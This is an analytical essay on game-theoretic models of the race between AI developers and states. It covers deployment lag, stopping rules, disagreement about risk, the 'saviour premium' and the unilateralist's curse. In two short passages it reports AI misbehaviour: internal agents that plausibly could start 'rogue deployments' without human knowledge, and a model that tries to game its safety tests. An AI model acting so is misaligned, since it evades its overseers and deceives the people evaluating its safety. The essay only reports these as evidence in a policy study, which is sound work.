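AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag L, the time between developing a capability and deploying it. Before deployment, the rival can't see the capability, and it produces neither profit nor risk. A firm that secretly races for the length of the lag builds a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival starts racing immediately after finding out.

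If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing is impossible whatever the lag. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold whatever the lag, because a firm loses by racing alone even if nobody ever notices (0.33 against 0.40 in the bottom row of the table). Between the cutoffs, it can hold only if the lag is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.6, the longest lag that works is about 0.09 units, or 2.6 years with a 30-year unit. With a hazard of 0.9, it is about 0.61 units, or 18 years.

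Those times are long because the example describes a slow industry, in which a firm at full speed raises its profits by about 7 percent a year if its rival stands still. If every rate were ten times higher, the longest tolerable lags would be about 3 and 22 months. A 3-month lag is short enough to matter for real developers.

With a lag, both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every level of hazard. If the danger is severe, secrecy can't destroy an agreement to pace, but the firms still might not reach one.

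Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists such evaluators, with access like that of employees, among Amodei's proposed principles for legislation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of something similar, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them.

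The pilot is good evidence that companies can give outsiders access, but weaker evidence that rivals can learn enough to keep an agreement. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and all of them could request redactions. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities, which a firm would need to know whether its rival has pulled ahead.

METR's findings also give reason to doubt the model's assumption that risk begins at deployment. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, though not to make them very robust. If AI systems used only internally are dangerous too, racing in secret exposes a firm to disaster sooner, which makes it less tempting than in the model.

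### How far rivals go before stopping

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a related case in which two firms can stop but can't start again. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops. The hazard comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so once both have stopped they can profit safely.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the most advanced technology ends up between a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced beyond the starting point. The upper limit is where a firm tied with its rival would stop if it believed the rival was about to stop. At each point, the firm compares the hazard with the rate at which another step would increase its profits.

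In one example, the firms compete for shares of a prize, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The floor is then a technology level of about 1.9, and the ceiling is about 3.5. If the shares didn't depend on who was ahead, the floor and ceiling would both be 1.0, so rivalry leads the firms to take the technology much further despite the hazard. Doubling the initial hazard lowers the floor to 0.9 and the ceiling to 1.7.

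The ceiling holds because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it stop and, with no competitor still racing, will want to stop too.

That reasoning weakens when news is slow. Fudenberg and Koh take a case in which α is 0.5, β is 0.25, r is 0.1 and the hazard is constant at 1, so that the firms would already like to stop together. If a unit of time is a year, the chance of disaster during the first year of racing is 63 percent. Stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current annual profit, and racing forever is worth 1.18 times. Even so, racing forever is an equilibrium if a firm learns of its rival's stop only after an average delay of more than

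(λ − α + β) / (rα),

or 15 years. With a hazard of 0.6 the limit is 7 years. As in the model with a deployment lag, greater danger makes slow news easier to tolerate.

When news travels faster than this, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would like the other to stop first, so they may overshoot the point where they should have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under conditions that hold in this example, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in news once that delay is short enough.

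These results depend on the danger ending when development ends. If it persists, stopping protects a firm only from further increases in the hazard. The firm then stops when its profit growth falls below the hazard's yearly increase divided by the sum of r and the hazard. If r is 0.1 and the hazard is rising by 0.1 a year, a firm facing a hazard of 0.1 stops if its profits are growing by less than 50 percent a year. At a hazard of 0.4, it stops only if they are growing by less than 20 percent. A higher hazard prolongs the race in this case, because a firm that expects to be ruined anyway has little left to protect.

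### A rival that might never stop

So far each firm has known that its rival would stop if it made sense to. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for the possibility that the rival is a type that never stops, whatever happens. They keep the hazard at 1 and the other numbers as before. Trust is a firm's belief that its rival is the ordinary, rational type. If news of a stop takes two years to arrive on average, there are three zones:

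| Belief that the rival is rational | What can happen between two rational firms |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | They always race until disaster |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | They may stop at once, or race until disaster |
| Above 17.4% | They may stop at once, and the chance that they never stop is limited |

In the highest zone, the limit on the chance that both race forever falls quickly as trust rises. When trust is 50 percent, the limit is about 4 percent.

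The zones begin at such low levels of trust because the example is so dangerous. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.74, only 0.44 less than it would get by racing, whereas a successful joint stop is worth 10. Firms that see less danger need to trust each other more. At a hazard of 0.6, for example, the middle zone disappears and two rational firms always race until disaster if trust is below about 38 percent.

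Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make cooperation harder. Two rational firms might plan to stop on the same day, but each can keep going for a while to check that the other has stopped. The sooner the news arrives, the less a firm loses by checking. If trust is about 8 percent, the firms can stop together when news takes more than 2.3 years on average to arrive. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, both wait for confirmation and race to disaster. If it takes less than seven months, a firm gains by stopping first, because its rival will soon follow. If trust is below about 5 percent, no speed of news is enough to make the firms stop.

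Fudenberg and Koh treat the rival that never stops as irrational. It could also be interpreted as a rival that sees no danger, though this is not part of their model. In the example, if one firm put the hazard at 1 and its rival put it below 0.25, the rival would find it profitable to keep going whatever the first firm did. It would be rational but behave just like the irrational type. The interpretation fits imperfectly because evidence of danger could change the mind of a firm that was merely mistaken, while the type in the model never changes course.

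Neither paper includes this kind of disagreement. In both, the firms know how the hazard depends on capability, and each knows that the other knows it. They may be unsure what a rival is building or whether it will ever stop, but they agree, correctly, about how dangerous the technology is.

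## What happens when rivals disagree about the risk?

Real rivals have to guess how dangerous the technology is, and they have few facts to settle disagreements. *Against racing to AGI* calls the difficulty of alignment hotly disputed, partly because nobody can get decisive evidence either way until sufficiently capable systems exist. Rendall and colleagues expect even people trying to act responsibly to disagree about what is safe. They add that racing encourages secrecy, which makes the question harder to debate in public.

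Most formal models of the AI race leave out disagreement about the risk. Abraham and colleagues model two countries that perceive the same risk. They suggest two extensions: incomplete information, where a country knows things its rival doesn't, and differing perceptions, where countries draw different conclusions from the same facts. Roussel and colleagues say states act on what they perceive, but their model treats the harm from losing control as an objective quantity, and they too leave differing beliefs to future work. Tan does model unequal beliefs, but only about whose system is safer, and describes those beliefs as ad hoc.

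Rivals may also disagree about how dangerous the technology is in anyone's hands. Papenhausen's model is simple enough to show what happens then.

### A worried player and an unworried one

Suppose winning the race is worth 10, losing it −4 and disaster −90. A player who puts the risk of disaster at 20 percent is in an assurance game, one who puts it at 5 percent is in a prisoner's dilemma, and one who puts it at 2 percent is in deadlock. Two players who disagree about the risk may therefore rank the outcomes of the same race differently.

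Here a worried player, who puts the risk at 20 percent, faces an unworried one, who puts it at 2 percent. The worried player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Unworried player pauses | Unworried player races |
|---|---|---|
| **Worried player pauses** | 0, 0 | −21.2, 8 |
| **Worried player races** | −10, −5.72 | −15.6, 1.14 |

The unworried player does better by racing whatever its rival does. The worried player would pause if its rival did too, but it can see that its rival will race, so it also races, because its expected payoff is −15.6 if it races and −21.2 if it pauses alone. They agree about who is racing and the odds of winning, but the worried player expects a heavy loss and the unworried player expects a small gain.

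If the less worried player instead puts the risk at 5 percent, racing is still its best reply, and both players still race. But the less worried player now expects a payoff of −1.65 from the mutual race, so both would prefer a mutual pause.

If two players both put the risk at 20 percent, there are two equilibria, and which one they reach depends on trust. If one of them instead puts it at 2 percent, the only equilibrium is the race. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) reaches a related result for coordination games in which each player has slightly different private information. If the players openly disagree enough about the payoffs, only one equilibrium remains. That makes behaviour easier to predict, but the equilibrium need not be a good one.

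### The less worried rival decides

Without enforcement, a mutual pause can hold only if each player's perceived risk is above its own catastrophe threshold. With the payoffs in the example, both estimates must exceed 10 percent. Two players who each put the risk at 11 percent could keep a pause, but a player at 60 percent and one at 9 percent could not, even though their average estimate is about three times as high. If the less worried player stays at 9 percent, raising the other's estimate from 20 to 60 percent would not change what either player does.

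This weakens Roussel and colleagues' argument that a moratorium may be closer than people assume because the perceived harm from losing control is rising. As evidence, they cite open letters from researchers, American opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. But much of that evidence would also appear if only people who were already worried became more worried, and that would not change the views of the least worried government that is able to race.

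It may also be unclear whose belief counts as a government's. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on strategy under uncertainty, points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders see the uncertainty differently, even within one government. If the people who control the programme put the risk at 2 percent, a scientific adviser's greater worry doesn't move the state above the threshold.

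Players can also race because they wrongly think they disagree. A player that puts the risk at 20 percent pauses only if it thinks its rival is at least 36 percent likely to pause. Suppose two players both put the risk at 20 percent, but each thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the other puts it at 2 percent. Each then gives the other at most a 30 percent chance of pausing, so both race. Both would have preferred to pause, and both were worried enough to keep an agreement. Abraham and colleagues therefore think cooperation has to rest on common knowledge of the risks, where each side knows what the other knows.

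In some models, a sufficiently worried player stops racing even though its rival continues. For two equal states in Roussel and colleagues' model, with the winner's advantage at 1 and σ at 0.1, a mutual pause holds only if the harm from disaster is more than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. A state pauses against a racer only if that ratio exceeds 8.9. If one state puts the ratio at 5 and the other at 1, both race. If the more worried state raises its estimate to 10, it pauses and the other races alone, which raises the other's chance of winning to 82 percent. In their paper, this outcome, called Subversion, requires one state to have a substantial lead, but in this example a difference in belief is enough.

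Disagreement about risk is less dangerous in climate policy. Kiseleva (2016), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Climate Catastrophes*, models three kinds of policymaker. Strong sceptics deny that people are changing the climate. Weak sceptics accept that emissions cause warming but deny that it could become catastrophic, while science-based policymakers accept both. Kiseleva argues that the world can still avoid a catastrophe even if every policymaker is a sceptic. Weak sceptics still worry about ordinary warming, and partial restraint helps because the danger depends on total emissions, whereas in Papenhausen's model a single racer brings back the whole risk.

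Part of the climate result could still apply to AI. A government that doesn't believe AI will escape control might still hold back because it fears misuse or a war between great powers, which Abraham and colleagues count as part of the same shared harm.

### What the worried side could offer

The remedy depends on which game the less worried rival is in. A rival that puts the risk at 5 percent is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it would break a pause if it could do so without being detected. But if each side would notice at once when the other started racing, this rival would agree to a pause and comply, because breaking the agreement would only lower its payoff from 0 to −1.65.

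A rival that puts the risk at 2 percent is in deadlock because it expects a payoff of 1.14 from the race and 0 from the pause. Even a perfectly verified treaty would leave it worse off by its own estimate, so enforcement alone won't persuade it to sign. Someone has to convince it that the risk is higher or make the pause worth more to it.

The worried player can compensate the unworried player for agreeing to pause. Moving from a mutual race to a mutual pause is worth 15.6 to the worried player, while the unworried player loses only 1.14. If the worried player transfers something worth between 1.14 and 15.6 in return for the pause, both expect to be better off. The concession can be worth less to the receiver than to the giver, as long as the receiver values it at more than about 7 percent of what the giver loses by making it.

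The price depends heavily on monitoring. If the breaker of a pause would be certain to win, the unworried player compares the payment with the 8 it could get by racing alone. If its rival would notice immediately and race too, it compares the payment with 1.14. The smallest payments that would keep different rivals in a pause, assuming that payment stops when the pause does, are as follows:

| Less worried rival's estimate of the risk | If the other side notices at once | If the breaker is sure to win |
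|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 10 |
| 2% | 1.14 | 8 |
| 5% | 0 | 5 |
| 9% | 0 | 1 |
| 11% | 0 | 0 |

A player that puts the risk at 20 percent would pay up to 15.6 under immediate detection. Without detection it would pay only up to 10, because beyond that it would rather break the pause itself. So in this example it could just afford to buy restraint even from a rival that saw no danger.

*Preventing Controversial Catastrophes* (Baker, Hollifield and Osambela, 2018) studies payments of this kind in a model of economic disasters. An optimist and a pessimist disagree about how likely a disaster is but agree on how bad it would be. A policy could reduce the danger but would lower everyone's consumption, and both have to approve it. If they can't compensate each other, the policy can cost no more than the less willing of the two would pay, but with compensation they can agree to a costlier one. Disagreement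 lowers what they will jointly pay to eliminate disasters by as much as 40 percent without compensation and about 32 percent with it.

Most of that fall comes from financial markets. The pessimist can buy insurance from the optimist, who expects to pay out rarely. The pessimist then has less need for public policy, and the optimist doesn't want to lose the income from selling insurance. Nobody can sell insurance against a disaster that kills both buyer and seller, so the percentages don't apply to an AI catastrophe. Without this private protection, the worried side should be more willing to pay for public protection.

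*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), from the series on AI chips that includes Aarne and Petrie's treaty model, describes several possible concessions. States could share access to their leading models, possibly at a market price, on chips that prevent the receiver from extracting the model or removing its safeguards. They could also give each other a veto, for instance through operating licences that let each bloc disable much of the other's computing power. A lagging state could use that veto to bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology.

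A concession keeps a rival in a pause only if the rival would lose the concession by leaving. In one version of the proposal for sharing models, the giver can't take back what it shares. This reassures the receiver but also lets it keep the benefit if it starts racing. Operating licences don't have this problem, since a state that broke the agreement could lose much of its computing power.

Offering to share the winnings of a race can make a complete halt harder to negotiate, because it makes the race more attractive to a player who sees little danger. If the loser's payoff rose from −4 to 4, the unworried player would expect 5.06 from a mutual race instead of 1.14, so it would have to be offered more than four times as much to pause. The worried player would also gain less from the pause, 12.4 instead of 15.6. In Tan's model, sharing the prize does weaken the motive for deploying first,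 which is why he recommends it.

Bargaining is also difficult because beliefs are private. A government that puts the risk at 5 percent, and would sign a well-monitored treaty without being paid, has reason to claim that its estimate is 2 percent and ask for payment. The worried side can't easily tell whether that claim is true.

Persuading the unworried player avoids the payment, and its estimate of the risk may not need to change much. Under immediate detection, raising that estimate from 2 percent to just above 3.2 percent would take the player out of deadlock. Without detection, the estimate would have to reach 10 percent. Good monitoring therefore reduces both the payment and the persuasion needed for a deal.

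But warnings from a rival are easy to distrust. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a developer whose model makes a sophisticated attempt to game its safety tests. The developer may want other countries to know so that they take more care, but countries that can't verify the report may suspect a trick to slow them down. The paper proposes that data centres keep tamper-resistant records of their work that outsiders could check.

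### Disagreements that look the same from outside

A rival may refuse to pause even if its estimate of the risk isn't low. Each rival below differs from the player at 20 percent in one respect and would break a mutual pause.

| How the rival differs | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the risk at 2%, not 20% | 0 | 8 | 1.14 | −5.72 | Deadlock |
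| Values disaster at −30, not −90 | 0 | 2 | −3.6 | −9.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Values winning at 30, not 10 | 0 | 6 | −7.6 | −21.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Expects a 15% chance of disaster even during a pause | −13.5 | −10 | −15.6 | −21.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The last three already agree with the worried player that the risk from a race is 20 percent, so telling them this would not change their conduct. More alarming evidence could, but they would need to put the risk at about 25 percent before they kept an unenforced pause, compared with 10 percent for a rival with the original payoffs.

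Addressing a rival's other reasons for racing may work better. The rival that expects disaster even during a pause may be thinking of a country or company outside the agreement. If bringing that outsider in lowered the remaining risk below about 11 percent, the rival would keep the pause without changing its view of racing. It might also agree to pause if a research programme seemed likely to make progress during that time. A rival that values winning at 30 is more likely to respond to doubts about how much superintelligence would give the winner. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) finds vast differences in what people expect AI to bring, and warns that those who see a winner-take-all contest may race to avoid being subordinated.

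People can support the same pause while disagreeing about its effects. In one experiment with their model, Baker and colleagues let the optimist and pessimist disagree about whether a policy works. If the disagreement is strong enough, both support the policy even when each thinks its overall effects are bad, because each expects to profit from betting against the other. Even without a financial market, AI rivals could both support a pause because each expects to catch up or pull ahead during it. At least one would be disappointed and might then want to leave the agreement.

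Rivals may also disagree about who would win. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that a side with better odds can be in deadlock when its rival isn't. At a perceived risk of 5 percent, a player that expects to win a mutual race 80 percent of the time values the race at 2.34, so it prefers racing to a mutual pause. If both players believe they have an 80 percent chance, both are in deadlock, even though they agree about the risk. Each would want an enforceable treaty only if it put the risk above 7.4 percent. Evidence about who was ahead could also make a treaty appealing, since a player that lowered its estimated chance of winning to 50 percent would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

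A rival's actions therefore reveal little about its beliefs. The worried player in the first table also races, so an outsider could easily mistake it for an unworried one. Rivals' statements may not help much either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that American companies have used talk of a race with China to attract resources and justify lighter regulation when no real race existed. If the Chinese government believed such talk, it would conclude that its rival was certain to race, which in an assurance game is enough reason to race too.

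## Why would a developer who thinks alignment is hard join the race?

Some people building advanced AI say it could kill everyone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 (the document an American company files before selling shares to the public) of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. The worried player in the previous section raced because the danger was the same whoever won, and winning was better than losing. Many developers instead think the danger depends on who wins, and that they would be more careful than whoever would otherwise win.

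### The saviour premium

Suppose a careless rival is certain to build a dangerous system, and the first system built will prevent any other. A more careful developer that joins the race might win it, and the world would get the safer system. Everyone benefits from that chance, including people who wish nobody were racing. The developer only has to believe that its system is safer than the rival's, not that it is safe.

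Suppose a developer faces the usual payoffs of 10 for winning, −4 for losing and −90 for disaster. It thinks its own system would have a 40 percent chance of causing disaster and its rival's a 70 percent chance. If it stays out, its expected payoff is 0.3 × (−4) + 0.7 × (−90), or −64.2. Joining with an even chance of winning raises its expected payoff to −47.1 and lowers the overall chance of disaster from 70 to 55 percent.

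This extra motive is the saviour premium from Tan's model. Let q₁ be the risk from the developer's own system and q₂ the risk from its rival's. Deploying first is worth (1 − q₁)W − q₁|D|, and letting the rival deploy is worth (1 − q₂)L − q₂|D|. The difference between them is

(1 − q₁)W − (1 − q₂)L + |D|(q₂ − q₁).

The last term, the premium, is the size of the disaster multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of success. It is zero when the two risks are equal, which is the cancellation described earlier. In the example, it is 90 × 0.3, or 27, out of a total difference of 34.2. Joining at even odds gives the developer half of that total.

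Because the premium grows with the size of the disaster, a small perceived difference in safety can be reason enough to deploy first. With an investment cost of 1 and a loss of 90 from a disaster, a developer that thinks it is just over one percentage point safer than its rival would deploy first even if the technology were worth nothing to it. Tan concludes that the people who most fear a catastrophe, and most distrust their rivals' precautions, have the strongest incentive to race.

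That conclusion depends on the rival deploying anyway. If the rival would pause, racing is worth −30 to the developer in the example and pausing is worth 0. The developer should join the race only if it is at least 64 percent sure that the rival will race regardless of what the developer does. A worse disaster raises that threshold, to 72 percent if the disaster is ten times worse. Greater fear of disaster therefore weakens the argument for joining unless the developer is certain that the rival will race, in which case it strengthens it.

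The premium also depends on how much a developer's care reduces the risk, which is different from how hard alignment is. If alignment is easy, a careful developer might run a 1 percent risk and a careless one 5 percent, and the premium is only 3.6. If alignment is nearly hopeless, the risks might be 95 and 98 percent, and the premium is 2.7. The premium is largest in between, when a careless developer would fail but a careful one would have a good chance of success.

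### What the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic said

In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, contains both premises of the saviour argument, that somebody will build the technology regardless and that the likely winner is the wrong one. Altman also proposed making safety "a first-class requirement". In another email, he planned bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

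The founders worried about more than accidents. Musk wrote in February 2016 that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". This is a fear about L, the payoff from a rival's safe victory. It would give a developer a reason to race even if its own system were no safer than DeepMind's.

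OpenAI's public argument was milder. At its launch in December 2015, OpenAI (2015) said that once human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for all above its own interest. According to its 2018 Charter, such an institution has to compete because policy work and advocacy would not be enough without a place at the cutting edge of capabilities.

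The Charter also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise follows from the saviour argument, because a developer that races only to stop careless developers from building AGI first loses its reason to race when the leader is careful. But the Charter doesn't specify who would judge whether a rival was careful enough, and *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) does not repeat the promise.

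Anthropic's argument for its founding relies more on research. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says a major reason the company exists is that safety researchers need to work on the most advanced models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will need such a model to prove it. On this account, a careful developer can do good without winning the race, because it can use its findings to help other developers make their systems safer or to persuade them to stop.

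*Core views* sets out three scenarios without saying how hard alignment is. In the optimistic one, existing methods are nearly enough. In the intermediate one, a catastrophe is plausible but a large research effort could prevent it, and Anthropic expects its work to matter most there. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very powerful systems safe, and Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and warn others. This roughly matches the pattern of the premium, which is small when alignment is very easy or nearly impossible. But Anthropic says the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. A developer that joined because it hoped for the intermediate scenario might not find out in time that it was in the pessimistic one.

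By January 2026 Anthropic was making the saviour argument outright. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its AI to have, calls the company's position "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

### If joining makes the rival less careful

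The calculation so far assumes that the rival behaves the same whether or not the developer joins. But a new competitor may make the rival hurry, or may share safety methods that would make the rival's system less dangerous. In this table, the rival's risk is 70 percent if the developer stays out, which gives staying out a value of −64.2. The developer's own risk is 40 percent unless a column shows a different figure.

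| Rival's risk after the developer joins | Value of joining at even odds | Overall chance of disaster | Own risk above which joining doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −42.8 | 50% | 83% |
| 70% | −47.1 | 55% | 74% |
| 80% | −51.4 | 60% | 66% |
| 90% | −55.7 | 65% | 57% |

If joining pushes the rival's risk up to 80 percent, the developer in the example should still join, but it should not if its own risk were above about 66 percent. A developer with a risk of 63 percent would gain by joining because it also values winning, even though joining would raise the overall chance of disaster from 70 to 71.5 percent. People who don't care which company wins should therefore want a stricter standard for joining than the company applies to itself.

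Whether joining the race makes it safer also depends on the developer's odds of winning. Suppose again that the rival's risk rises to 80 percent. A developer with a risk of 40 percent then lowers the overall danger only if its chance of winning is greater than one in four. A careful company that is too weak to win, but strong enough to frighten the leader, increases the danger by joining.

OpenAI's arrival provoked a reaction. On the day of the launch, Altman wrote that he had heard DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined, and he suggested raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000. Two months later, Musk told colleagues that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, and asked for "a high sense of urgency". These emails show rivals bidding for the same researchers, but they don't show anyone taking less care. The urgency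 was also there from the beginning, and some of it came from OpenAI's founders. In January 2016, a correspondent whose name is blacked out warned Musk that giving the technology away might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer.

In *Core views*, Anthropic wrote that it had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave safety researchers working on systems far behind the frontier. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for research, and released it only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that this restraint didn't last. It claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early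 investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier, then released models that did, beginning with Claude 3 Opus.

Defenders can point to influence in the other direction. Anthropic published the first safety framework for frontier models in September 2023, with rules for what to do as capabilities grow. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which have served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is an argument for the first row of the table. The spread of these frameworks is good evidence that companies copy each other's policies, but it doesn't show how much safer their systems became, and nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

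The saviour argument also rests on a more basic assumption, that the careless rival's system does no harm if the careful developer wins. Suppose instead that either system can cause a disaster, as in the earlier model with independent risks. With risks of 40 and 70 percent, the chance of at least one disaster is 82 percent, and joining is worth −73.3, less than staying out. The earlier threshold of about 7.5 percent then applies to the developer's own risk, however reckless its rival is. A developer that makes the saviour argument therefore needs a plan for what happens to the other systems after it wins.

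### Helping the more careful developer

Investors, governments and people looking for a job face a similar choice when they decide which developer to support. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled the effect of giving one developer cheaper computing power. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety. The odds that its system is safe are

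s = A × Xᵅ / pᶿ,

where X is the computing power spent on safety and p is performance. The exponent α is how well safety responds to spending, and θ is how much harder it becomes to achieve as performance rises. A is the productivity of safety work. A developer that thinks A is low thinks safety is expensive, which is close to believing that alignment is hard.

Developers can disagree about A, and each knows what the other believes. Overestimating A is dangerous because the odds of a safe outcome are proportional to it. If a developer believes A is 100 when it is really 10, and spends enough to get what it thinks are odds of 19 to 1 (a 5 percent risk), the true odds are 1.9 to 1 (a 34 percent risk).

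The equations have no convenient exact solution, so Jensen and colleagues had a computer adjust each developer's spending in response to the other's until neither would change anything. They repeated this for many combinations of parameter values, and they describe the results as robust observations about the model rather than proofs.

In the main comparison, one developer correctly believes that A is 10, the other is too optimistic and believes it is higher, and one of them gets computing power at half price. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster and the second developer is far too optimistic, helping the first is always safer than helping the second. If the second is only a little too optimistic, helping the second can be safer. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than its competitor is often less safe than helping nobody.

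A related result comes from a version of the model in which caution means expecting a disaster to do more harm, rather than thinking safety is harder to achieve. In that version, helping the less cautious developer is often the better choice. Jensen and colleagues explain this by how competitors respond. When the cautious developer gets help, its competitor cuts corners to keep up, and the cautious developer may be unable to make up for the lost safety. When the less cautious developer gets help, it has less need to hurry, and its cautious competitor won't sacrifice much safety to catch up.

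Unlike a smaller subsidy, a very large one lets either developer make its system as safe as anyone likes, because nobody else can compete. But a developer that wants the technology soon for its own sake will hurry even without a rival.

These results give the saviour argument only qualified support. It works for a developer that is much more cautious than its rivals, but help can backfire when the differences between companies are small, and small differences are the hardest for an outsider to judge. The result for very different beliefs also fails if every racer's system can cause a disaster. The model has a fixed set of competitors, so it covers strengthening a developer already in the race but not starting a new one. Jensen and colleagues add that a developer that cared only about safety, not winning, would behave differently from any in their model.

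### The most optimistic founder goes first

Whether to start an AI company is a decision that many groups can make separately, and it takes only one to go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this produces too many bad initiatives even if everyone means well. Each person estimates the value of an action to the world, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. When the action is really harmful, most people will see that it is, but the one who most overestimates it may still go ahead. If each person has a probability p of making that mistake, the probability that at least one of N people does is

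1 − (1 − p)^N.

In one example, an action does harm equal to one standard deviation of the errors people make in estimating its value. A single person wrongly takes the action 16 percent of the time. The probability that at least one person takes it rises to about 50 percent with four people and 82 percent with ten.

The model assumes that the action has the same value whoever takes it. Founders who use the saviour argument deny this, because they think they would do it better. But the same selection applies to their estimates of themselves. In the earlier case where joining pushes the rival's risk up to 80 percent, a developer should join only if its own risk is below about 66 percent. Suppose ten groups are considering joining, each would really run a risk of 76 percent, and their estimates of that risk have a standard error of 10 points. Most will correctly stay out, but there is an 82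 percent chance that at least one will join, sincerely believing that it is unusually careful.

The saviour premium is better treated as separate from this curse, although Tan presents it as a formal version of the curse. The premium gives even a developer with perfectly accurate beliefs a reason to join, while the curse comes from errors and would arise even among people with no rival. The two reinforce each other because a developer that overestimates its own care still sees a premium in joining.

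Bostrom and colleagues describe a case from the history of the atomic bomb that closely resembles the AI companies' situation. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind after war broke out, because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. He told colleagues, which set off the British project. He had judged the physics and his own motives correctly, but he later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and he left the Manhattan Project.

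One remedy is for people to pool their information before acting. Each person can also ask what is likely to be true if they are the only one in favour. When the true values of initiatives vary as much as the errors do, each of two people should act only if their estimate of an initiative's value is more than about half a standard deviation above zero. With four people, each should act only if their estimate is more than one standard deviation above zero. They can also let the group decide. American microbiologists did this in 1974, when they stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference at Asilomar the following February could agree on safety rules.

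The second remedy is of limited use to founders of AI companies. Most people who haven't started one were not in a position to and never judged whether it would be good for the world, so their inaction is weak evidence about whether it would be. A vote among the companies now at the frontier has the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to act only because they decided long ago that acting would be wrong, and leaving them out biases the vote towards going ahead.

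Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history doesn't clearly support them, since people who defied their contemporaries have achieved a great deal. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures. A good record with inventions whose damage people could repair is also weak evidence about AI, whose damage they might not survive.

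### When every developer thinks it is the careful one

It is unusually easy for a developer to overestimate its own care. Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, complains that Anthropic's founding document does not discuss incentives. He writes that its founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to speed up, and that a claim that they would resist it needs a much longer defence. The pressure has grown since. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion that is losing allies in the safety movement it came from. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it plays down the danger quite a lot.

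Having an incentive to believe something doesn't make the belief false. Altman's first email to Musk was private and predates OpenAI, so it can't have been written to please investors or regulators. But sincere people also overrate themselves. In the example, suppose the developer that puts its own risk at 40 percent would actually run the same 70 percent risk as its rival, and that joining raises the rival's risk to 80 percent. The developer thinks joining is worth −51.4, but the true value is −66.4, which is worse than staying out.

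The founders' claims also contradict each other. Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of the same reasoning. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI so that Google would not build advanced AI first. Some of the people who trained GPT-3 at OpenAI then founded Anthropic. Musk later started xAI, saying it would correct what he saw as the faults of OpenAI and Google. Each new company was supposed to be safer than the existing ones but became another competitor that the next founder could cite as a reason to join the race.

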